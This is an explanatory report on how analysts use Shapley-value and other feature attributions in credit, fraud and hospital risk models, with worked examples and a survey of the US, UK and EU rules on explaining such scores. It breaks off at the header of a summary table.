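# Feature attributions in credit, fraud and clinical risk models: how analysts use them and what errors cost

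## Feature attributions and where analysts meet them

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a bad outcome is, such as a borrower defaulting, a payment being fraudulent or a hospital patient deteriorating. A statistical model, trained on past cases with known outcomes, calculates the score from data about the person or transaction. Practitioners call these inputs features (income, missed payments, respiratory rate). The organisation using the model sets a threshold and treats cases differently depending on which side of it their scores fall. Where to set the threshold is a business or clinical choice. For example, a bank that lowers its fraud threshold stops more fraud but also blocks more payments from honest customers.

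For decades a lender could read the reasons for a score directly off its model. In a logistic regression, the standard tool, each feature has a coefficient, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives that feature's part in the result. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), from FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, explains that the most complicated machine-learning models use hundreds or thousands of features, and that a feature's effect can vary in size and even direction from one applicant to the next. Such a model therefore has no single coefficient to read for each feature. Some lenders limit the model's complexity in advance, some apply a second method after training to explain its outputs, and some do both. An explanation produced after training is called a post-hoc explanation. For tabular data, the rows and columns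 that banks and hospitals keep, it is usually a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered one score.

### A loan, a payment and a patient

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked in the model-risk department of the US bank Wells Fargo, explain the lending case step by step in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The lender fits a model $p(x)$ for the probability of default to its records of past customers, chooses a threshold $\tau$, and declines an application when $p(x) > \tau$. For example, a lender with a threshold of 10% would decline a hypothetical credit card applicant whose predicted probability of default is 14%. To explain why, it picks a reference point that it would accept, such as an applicant with a predicted probability of 3%, and divides the gap between the two among the features. Nair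 and colleagues prefer to measure the gap in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, because developers typically fit these models on that scale. Here the gap is about 1.66. Card utilisation (the share of her card limits that the applicant is using) might account for 0.70 of it, missed payments for 0.55, recent credit inquiries for 0.35 and a short time at her address for 0.06.

Software then sorts the list and matches the largest entries to reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "too many recent inquiries". The codes go into the adverse action notice, the letter that US law requires after a refusal. In a fully automated process, nobody at the lender looks at the attribution before the letter goes out. If the score is close to the threshold, or something in the file looks odd, an underwriter may read the attribution beside the application and the credit report, then approve, decline or ask for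 documents. US rules generally allow thirty days from a completed application to notify the applicant, so the underwriter can take days if needed. The applicant gets a few phrases, usually without the numbers behind them, and has to work out from those whether the lender had her facts right and what she might do differently.

Fraud teams have much less time. Suppose a long-standing customer sends £1,900 at two in the morning, from a new phone, to an account she has never paid. The bank's model scores the payment above the threshold, so the payment system holds it and creates an alert for a person to review. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a paper on explainable AI (XAI) by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), describes a review screen that the researchers modelled on professional tools. Several of them work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The screen shows the score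 and its percentile, a bar chart of the attributions, and plain-language reason codes derived from the same attributions. For the held payment, the new phone and the new payee would have long bars pushing the score up, and the customer's ten years with the bank would have a shorter bar pulling it down. The analyst can look through the account history or ring the customer, and then has to choose between risk and no risk, which in practice means blocking the payment or releasing it.

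How long that analyst has for each alert depends mostly on the threshold. Ten analysts on eight-hour shifts have 4,800 minutes in total. If the model raises 500 alerts a day, each alert gets a little under ten minutes; a lower threshold that raised 1,500 would leave about three. Time also limits which attribution methods a fraud team can run. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe production systems that must respond within milliseconds.

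In a hospital, a deterioration model recalculates a patient's risk score as new vital signs and laboratory results reach the electronic record. For example, a 71-year-old man two days after bowel surgery might see his score rise from 35 to 68 overnight on a ward where the alert threshold is 60. The main drivers listed on the display are a faster respiratory rate, more supplementary oxygen and a raised lactate (a blood marker that often rises when tissues are short of oxygen). The ward nurse, who has other patients to look after, will probably see the display first and has a few minutes to decide whether to go to the bedside now, repeat the observations, or call a doctor or the hospital's rapid response team. Whoever comes then decides about tests, fluids, antibiotics or a transfer to intensive care.

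These readers use the list of feature attributions for different things, which affects how much harm a mistake in it can do. A nurse can check the list against the patient's condition. A fraud analyst can check it against the transaction history and perhaps call the customer. A declined applicant has only the letter, which she reads after the lender has decided.

### The Shapley value

Most attributions in these settings are Shapley values or approximations to them. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the rule divides the output among the features. The amount a feature such as credit utilisation adds can depend on which other features have already been included, so the rule averages that amount over every order in which the features could be added.

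For example, a model with two features might give a risk score of 10 when neither high card utilisation nor missed payments is present, 20 with high utilisation alone, 30 with missed payments alone, and 60 with both.

| Order of joining | Utilisation adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Missed payments first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
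| Average | 20 | 30 |

Utilisation receives 20 and missed payments 30. Together they account for the whole rise of 50, from 10 to 60.

For $d$ features the general formula for the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The square bracket is therefore the change in score when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two features, the fraction is ½ for both groups, which gives the plain averages in the table. With three features, there are four groups, weighted ⅓ for the empty group, ⅙ for each single feature and ⅓ for the pair.

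Shapley's rule has three properties that make it attractive for explaining a score. The shares add up to the total (efficiency), two features that always add the same amount receive the same share (symmetry), and a feature that never changes the output receives zero (the dummy property). Shapley's rule is the only one that has these properties and also meets a fourth condition, that the shares for a sum of two games equal the sum of the shares for each game.

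The same result follows without game theory if we ask how to split an interaction. In the example, utilisation alone adds 10 points and missed payments alone adds 20. Having both adds another 20 on top of those 30. Nair and colleagues show algebraically that each feature gets half of that joint effect, so utilisation gets 10 + 10 and missed payments gets 20 + 10. A purely additive model has no joint effects to split, so each feature's share can be read directly from the model. The Shapley calculation is therefore useful only when features interact, which is also when a single number per feature leaves out the most.

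### SHAP, LIME and the background

The exact formula needs the score for every possible group of features, and there are $2^d$ groups. Forty features, roughly the number in the simplest underwriting model that FinRegLab tested, give about 1.1 trillion groups. SHAP, a family of methods and software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, makes the calculation practical. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, evaluates a sample of the groups and fits a simple additive formula to the results by weighted least squares. Very small and very large groups get the most weight. With ten features, a group of one counts seventy times as much as a group of five. The software also forces the shares to add up to the score. On the two-feature example, the regression returns 20 and 30, the same as the table, because no sampling is needed. For models that consist of many decision trees, a variant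 called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid most of the computation. If that is still too slow, a fraud team can train a second model to predict the attributions in a single quick pass for each new case. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used such a model throughout their experiments.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, generates many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The attributions are the linear model's coefficients. If we apply LIME to the four scores from the Shapley calculation and halve a copy's weight for each feature that differs from the actual case, the best-fitting line gives utilisation about 23 and missed payments about 33. Before rounding, those sum to about 57, more than the actual rise of 50, and the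 line predicts about 58 for the case, while the model's score is 60. The totals differ because LIME estimates the model's slope near this one applicant, while Shapley values divide up the whole distance from a starting point. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for denial reasons because a declined applicant and an accepted one may be too far apart for a straight line to fit the model well between them.

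Both calculations relied on a score with some feature "absent", and most models cannot run with a blank input. The software has to put something in the gap, and the background distribution is the set of values it draws from. Suppose the background is a sample of 100 past applicants. To find the score with utilisation alone, the software keeps this applicant's utilisation, fills in missed payments from each of the 100 in turn, runs the model 100 times and averages. In symbols,

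$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{F \setminus S})\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ are the actual values of the features that count as present, and the rest come from the background. The starting score of 10 in the example is then the average with both features filled in this way. A background can also be one fixed reference, called a baseline, like the accepted applicant in the loan case; Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly set it at or near the best values of each predictor, and suggest that something like the median would be more reasonable. An attribution is therefore always a comparison with someone or something, and a different background can change the numbers and their order. Screens and letters seldom show which one the software used.

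### How common attributions are

The most useful counts come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. Three quarters of the firms were using AI. Of those, 81% used some explanation method, and more than half used three or more. The most common were feature importance (72%) and Shapley-based explanations (64%).

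Only the second figure concerns individual cases. Feature importance in the survey's sense ranks the inputs for a model as a whole, so it cannot explain why one person was refused. FinRegLab confuses the two in its short description of SHAP. It says SHAP measures changes in the model's performance when features are removed, but a SHAP attribution for a single applicant measures changes in the model's output.

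The 64% is also a limited measure of use. If its base is the firms already using AI, as the wording suggests, it represents fewer than sixty firms. The survey counted methods per firm, so a bank that runs SHAP once a year to validate a model counts the same as one that puts a SHAP bar chart on every analyst's screen. Still, there are many applications where the methods could be in daily use. A third of respondents used AI for fraud detection, and another 31% expected to within three years. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and suits TreeSHAP well, made up 32% of all reported uses. Even with these tools available, only 34% of firms reported complete understanding of the AI they used, while 46% reported partial understanding. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers.

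The two regulators published a newer edition on 26 October 2026. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), from the Scottish technology news site DIGIT, reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full survey, and that 86% were using AI. The regulators cautioned against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and the scope had changed. The article gives no figure for explanation methods, so the 64% is a two-year-old figure for a smaller group of firms. The new findings suggest that people still make most of the decisions that matter to customers. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) for decision support, but no more than 9% used them, or expected to within a year, for tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Outside suppliers accounted for 53%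 of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. An analyst at a firm with this constraint may well be reading an attribution that no one at the firm can recompute.

Bank executives expect less human review. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) covers a survey of 300 executives in 31 countries that the research firm FT Longitude ran in June and July 2026. Ten percent said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks, and 76% expected this within five years. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, paid for the research, and the 63% who agreed they "would consider" a less transparent model did not commit to using one. But if the forecast is even partly right, a growing share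 of attributions will go into letters and audit files without an analyst seeing them first.

In the United States, FinRegLab wrote in 2023 that machine-learning models were deciding hundreds of thousands of credit applications every week. It gives no percentage for the use of explanation methods, but describes three jobs for which lenders need to know which features matter: finding the reasons for a denial, looking for features that disadvantage protected groups, and checking that a model relies on sensible relationships in the data. Only the first requires explaining one person's score. All of these surveys and interviews concern finance, so their percentages don't carry over to hospitals.

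### Errors of the model and errors of the explanation

When an analyst looks at a score and its attribution, either one can be wrong even if the other is right. The score may be a poor estimate of the risk, or the attribution may lack faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computes.

A credit bureau might have put somebody else's missed payments on the file of the applicant who scored 60 in the earlier example. With the right data, her score would be 20. The attribution gives missed payments 30 and utilisation 20, which describes the model's arithmetic exactly, even though the score is wrong. It is also useful to her, because a letter that lists missed payments gives her something to dispute.

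Now suppose the file is accurate and 60 is a fair score, but the software sampled too few groups of features and returned 35 for utilisation and 15 for missed payments, so the letter lists utilisation first. She pays down her cards and applies again, and the model correctly scores her at 30, the value for missed payments alone. If the lender declines anything above 25, it refuses her again.

The faulty pair, 35 and 15, also adds up to 50. KernelSHAP forces the attributions to sum to the required total, so an analyst can't treat bars that add up to the score as evidence that the attributions are correct.

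How sensible the drivers look is also a weak test of whether an attribution is accurate. Suppose a hospital model has learned that patients whom nurses check more often tend to be sicker, and its top driver for one patient is "number of observations in the last four hours". A doctor may dismiss that as a display error, even though it accurately describes a model that has partly learned to track the nurses' worry. If a faulty attribution put respiratory rate at the top instead, the doctor would probably find it convincing.

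Even when the model and software have no faults, a reader can mistake a feature's attribution for the amount the score would change if the feature changed. Utilisation has an exact attribution of 20 here, but lowering utilisation would reduce the score by 30, from 60 to 30, because its joint effect with missed payments would also disappear. Attributions don't measure responsiveness, which is how the score would change if a feature changed within the limits of what the person can actually change.

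Model errors tend to come to light eventually, but rarely from one case. Lenders can test a 14% predicted risk by checking whether about 14 in every 100 borrowers with that prediction default, because a single repayment does not show that the prediction was wrong. They can do this only for people they approved. Hospitals have a different problem. When an alert leads staff to treat a patient in time, the patient does not collapse, and the alert can look like a false alarm in the records.

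Waiting for outcomes does not help find explanation errors, because nothing the borrower does in the next two years will show whether utilisation should have been given 20 or 35. The only evidence is in the model itself, and someone has to get it by changing inputs and rerunning the model, or by comparing a quick attribution with a slower, more careful one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues made the second kind of comparison for their fast method. With a background that drew on ordinary past cases, it picked the same top feature as a long KernelSHAP run about 80% of the time, averaged over datasets and models. With a background of altered cases built to reach a different output, it did so 53% of the time. The long run is itself an estimate from samples, so these figures measure agreement with a better approximation, not with the exact answer, which would take the full $2^d$ evaluations.

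## What law and supervisors expect of analysts who use attributions

No US or European law requires a lender, a fraud team or a hospital to use Shapley values or any other attribution method. The rules set out what an organisation has to tell an applicant, a customer, a clinician or an authority, and mostly let it choose the method. Lenders have the heaviest duties, and in the United States they have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Fraud teams have few duties to explain their decisions, but one strict rule requires them to keep some information confidential. In US hospitals, the federal rules mostly concern what software vendors show to clinicians.

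### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lending discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. It also gives refused applicants a right to reasons, since a lender that has to write its reasons down will find it harder to hide a discriminatory one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the lender must send its notice within thirty days, and the notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and a lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

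The duty to give notice can arise in a conversation. In a CFPB example, a lender tells someone who has only asked about a mortgage that it would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy. This counts as denying an application, so the lender must give notice.

The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A letter can therefore comply without giving the size or direction of any attribution behind it.

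The same interpretation describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a credit score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. In one method the average comes from applicants who only just passed, and in the other it comes from all applicants. For a hypothetical scorecard with three factors, the choice changes the letter:

| | Payment history | Card utilisation | Length of credit history |
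|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 40 | 32 | 25 |
| Shortfall | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 55 | 45 | 28 |
| Shortfall | 20 | 25 | 18 |

If the letter has room for two reasons, the first method gives length of credit history and utilisation, the second gives utilisation and payment history, and both letters are lawful. The interpretation also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. The interpretation assumes a scorecard with separate points for each factor, which a model made of hundreds of decision trees does not have. With Shapley values, the background distribution serves as the comparison group. Nair and colleagues describe a baseline made of the best value of each predictor as common among lenders. This baseline matches neither of the two methods, so a lender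 that uses it has to rely on the "substantially similar" clause.

When an underwriter takes part in a credit decision, the reasons given to the applicant depend on the stage at which the application failed. If the score alone led to refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the application passed the score but the underwriter refused it after reading the file, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed, even if the model had also used those factors. If the score fell in a grey band that led to neither approval nor refusal, and the underwriter then refused the application, the reasons must come from both. An underwriter who declines someone over an odd bank statement but lets the software print the model's top four attributions as the reasons has sent an inaccurate notice, even if those attributions accurately describe the model.

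The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second list. When a lender refuses someone at least partly because of information in a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The lender must list these factors in order of their effect on the score. Regulation B has no such rule about order, so the faulty attribution that swapped utilisation and missed payments would matter more here, if both still appeared in the letter. The two lists are not interchangeable, because a score bought from a credit bureau may have been one input among many in the lender's own model. Under the official interpretation, the key factors behind a credit score do not count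 as the reasons for the refusal.

The applicant's rights also depend on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, where a refused borrower's rights vary with how the lender obtained the record. An attribution that lists "rent payments" as the top driver won't show which rules apply, so someone has to trace the feature back to its supplier.

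### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB explained how these duties applied to machine learning in two circulars, which told enforcement agencies how it read the law. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it said that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons. It repeated the point when it announced the next circular, saying that the requirement remains even if a company uses "complex algorithms and black-box credit models". In a footnote to the 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

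The CFPB's Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, concerned the sample form in Regulation B, which has a checklist of about two dozen common reasons for denying credit, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Proper use of the form satisfies the regulation, but the CFPB told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist if it did not "specifically and accurately" indicate their principal reasons. If a model marks an applicant down because of her profession, a letter citing insufficient income would probably break the law, in the CFPB's view. Lenders also had to disclose factors that would surprise the applicant, such as data from outside her credit file, according to a passage reproduced by Compliance Alliance, a service for bank compliance staff.

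Software that converts attributions into reason codes can give an applicant a false reason even when the attributions are faithful. This happens, for example, if the conversion table has no code for profession and assigns it the nearest code on the list.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which publishes legal manuals for consumer lawyers, counted 67 documents in the same withdrawal. The CFPB said that it now preferred to issue guidance only where doing so would reduce the burden on industry, and that it would review each document while none was in effect. It did not say that its reading of the law had been wrong. NCLC points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations did not change. Its readers sue lenders, so it has an interest in defending the circulars' arguments,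 but it is plainly right on this point because an agency can't repeal an act of Congress by withdrawing a circular.

In a submission to Democrats on a House committee, Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, described the withdrawn material as the CFPB's "key guidance" on adverse action notices and AI. For most purposes the loss is smaller than that description suggests, because the official interpretation requires lenders to describe accurately the factors actually scored, with no exception for complex models. The footnote on post-hoc explanations is a bigger loss, because Regulation B has no equivalent. Lenders must give accurate reasons, but no federal document in force directs them to check that their attribution method approximates the model well enough to supply those reasons.

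Changes to Regulation B in 2026 left the duty to give reasons intact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a rule, effective from 21 July, that removes the "effects test". Under that test, a neutral-looking lending practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others without good reason. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. It weakens the federal incentive to use attributions to search for features that disadvantage protected groups, which is one of the three jobs that FinRegLab described.

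### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors look at the model behind the letters. From 2011, their main text was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, including the gradient-boosted trees that many banks use for credit and fraud. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

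The agencies mention interpretability measures only briefly, when discussing conceptual soundness, the part of validation that examines a model's design. They write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while using "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They name no method and set no standard of faithfulness. Validation also includes outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares predictions with actual outcomes. This tests the model's score, but the guidance includes no similar test for the explanation of that score.

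Attribution software might count as a model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. KernelSHAP arguably fits that definition. The table that converts its output into reason codes probably does not, because the definition excludes deterministic rules. The agencies do not say whether attribution software counts, so a bank could validate its credit model thoroughly and never validate the software that produces the reasons.

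In their guidance, the agencies write that people who use a model's output benefit from understanding its limitations and from adding other analysis and information. For models from outside suppliers, where the bank may never see the code, sound practice includes understanding the design and monitoring the results.

The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An OCC rule already barred its examiners from criticising a bank for failing to comply with guidance alone. A bank therefore faces much more risk from sending an inaccurate adverse action notice, which violates Regulation B, than from never testing its attribution method, although the lack of testing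 may well cause inaccurate notices.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announced that the three agencies would soon request information about banks' use of AI. A month later, the law firm Goodwin reported in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) that the OCC's spring risk report listed "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of more advanced AI.

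On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of "super intelligence", its term for AI, adopted from an executive order. The framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection, but according to a footnote it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and the April principles apply to other models. It therefore adds little for a conventional credit model explained with SHAP. It would matter more to a bank that used a language model to read the attributions and draft the denial letter.

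Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among nine factors that a bank could weigh when it rates the risk of a use. The framework also distinguishes a person "in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before anyone acts on it, from a person "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. The fraud analyst with a held payment is in the loop, while a manager whose lender sends letters automatically is closer to being on it. The OCC's position is that the technology does not change a bank's legal obligations but may make an outcome harder to explain. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) stresses that the document is for examiners and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

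Better Markets criticized the framework on 23 November. Its main objection, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), was that the OCC had not addressed the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and had left banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. That describes the framework fairly, but the duty to give reasons never came from the framework. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision, which Regulation B already largely requires. It also proposes independent audits of lending models, which would be new and could test whether the reasons lenders give are true.

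Better Markets also complained that the OCC had omitted the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk. This seems overstated, since Morrison Foerster's summary includes a governance component in which the board and senior management may assign responsibilities and name accountable executives. However, "may" permits these steps without requiring them. A third complaint, that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, is stronger. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it, yet the governance component suggests that boards may establish one.

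Colorado's amended AI law, in force from 1 January 2027, takes a different approach. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. The applicant whose file contained somebody else's missed payments could spot the mistake in the data, even if a faulty attribution had left missed payments off the list of reasons. But when the data are accurate, a list of them won't show an applicant which item led to the denial, and the list could be very long for a model with hundreds of features.

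### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such a decision can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an argument long available to credit agencies, that they only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. Under the ruling, the score itself is an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a critical essay on these rights. The GDPR's restrictions therefore still apply when an underwriter approves whatever the score recommends.

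The Court explained what "meaningful information" means on 27 February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the company has to set out "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for her to see which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every computing step is not enough. The explanation has to let her understand the decision and challenge it.

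The Court suggested in the judgment that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An attribution does not measure this responsiveness, so a lender that sends only a ranked list of drivers has not given the explanation the Court described. The Court offered it as one possible form of explanation, however, and others may also be acceptable.

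The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Lenders that buy scores from outside suppliers need contracts that let them disclose this information to the authority or court.

For consumer loans, the new Consumer Credit Directive goes further. Under Article 18(8), consumers can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not solely automated. They can also give their point of view, request a review, and get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. SmarterArticles notes that member states' rules under the directive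 apply from 20 November 2026. Lenders will need someone who can explain a particular score to the consumer and reconsider it. An underwriter who can only read out the attribution bars on a screen will struggle to reconsider a score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a third right, which covers decisions that a deployer (the organisation using the system) bases on output from the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that score individuals' credit. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The Consumer Credit Directive will provide it for most consumer loans, so Article 86 should matter more for credit outside the directive,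 such as mortgages.

The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed the AI Act's start date for these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is safer to assume that applicants cannot count on Article 86 before then, because the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed. A lawyer could still argue that the right already exists, because Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the postponed obligations.

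From the same date, the Act will also require deployers to assign human oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The supplier must design the system so that those staff can interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Of all the rules here, this comes closest to a legal standard for how an analyst should read an attribution, but it includes no method for showing that an analyst has met it.

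### Fraud teams and the duty of silence

The AI Act's entry for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's payment-fraud model is therefore not high-risk under that entry, and customers have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a blocked payment. The GDPR still applies, and a fully automated decision to close someone's account could be significant enough to trigger its right to information. The exclusion is less certain to apply when a lender uses a fraud score in its credit decisions, because it depends on the system's purpose.

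US law has a similar gap. Refusing to authorise a card purchase at the till is not usually an adverse action under Regulation B, so the bank does not have to give the customer reasons. But a lender that turns down a credit application because it suspects fraud must give specific reasons, for example that it could not verify the applicant's identity.

US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's financial crime unit when they detect certain suspected offences, generally within thirty days. Federal law forbids the bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report, and the implementing rules also protect any information that would reveal that it exists. The underlying facts are not secret in the same way. An analyst may tell a customer that the bank held her payment because it came from a new phone and went to a new payee, but may not tell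 her that the bank filed a report or share any page of the case file that would reveal it.

UK rules apply to the £1,900 payment. Since October 2024, a UK bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days while it investigates. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons by the end of the next business day, unless that would be unlawful. Telling the customer would be unlawful if it amounted to "tipping off", the offence of revealing a report of suspected money laundering in a way likely to prejudice an investigation. The analyst also has a practical reason for caution, since the person on the phone may be the fraudster and could benefit from knowing which features had the largest attributions.

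SR 26-2 sets out what supervisors expect of the model itself, and it also replaced a separate 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work. A suspicious activity report has to explain in words what happened and why it looked suspicious. A list of attributions can help an analyst find the relevant transactions, but an investigator would learn very little about the customer's conduct from "the model gave device age a high value".

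### What a clinician must be able to review

In medicine, the main US question is whether software counts as a medical device. If it does, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it, and many products need FDA clearance before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices that measure the patient. It must work with information about the patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

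Attributions are relevant to the fourth condition because a list of the score's drivers looks like a basis that a clinician can review. A vendor that wants to stay outside FDA regulation therefore has a reason to display one. The FDA expects more than such a list. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, along with relevant facts about the particular case, such as missing or unexpected inputs. For the man recovering from bowel surgery, this would include a warning if the lactate result was twelve hours old, which an attribution would not reveal because it gives lactate a share of the score regardless of the result's age.

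The current guidance dates from January 2026 and is looser than the 2022 version. In 2022 the FDA held that software giving one specific recommendation fell outside the exemption. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgency is still an obstacle, because a clinician who must act at once has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. An alarm for a patient who may be deteriorating is therefore likely to count as a device even if it lists the features that drove it. If the model tracks repeated readings from a monitor, it may also fail the first condition.

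This rule applies to the product, and the FDA does not regulate how nurses or doctors practise medicine, so a clinician who ignores the list of drivers breaks no FDA rule. The exemption depends on whether the vendor intends the software to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, not on whether they actually do. Like the banking guidance, the FDA's guidance is not binding, although the statute behind it is law.

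From 1 January 2025, a 2024 rule known as HTI-1 required developers of federally certified electronic health record systems to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. These include the tool's intended use, its input features, the data used to develop it, and measures of its validity and fairness. The attributes describe the model as a whole, so a hospital could learn from them that the developers had tested the model only on younger patients, but not why one man's score rose from 35 to 68.

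In December 2025 the federal health-IT office proposed removing these "model card" requirements in a new rule, HTI-5, as part of wider deregulation. Hospitals that rely on the information would be wise to require it in their contracts with suppliers. Neither HTI-1 nor the FDA's guidance gives patients a right to be told which features drove their score.

In the EU, AI that forms part of a regulated medical device is usually classed as high-risk through product-safety law, and the digital omnibus postponed the duties for such systems to 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act does not cover these systems, because it applies only to uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage, so the Act may give a patient a right to an explanation of a triage decision but not of an alert on a hospital ward.

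### Who must tell whom

| Setting | Who must tell | Whom | What | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
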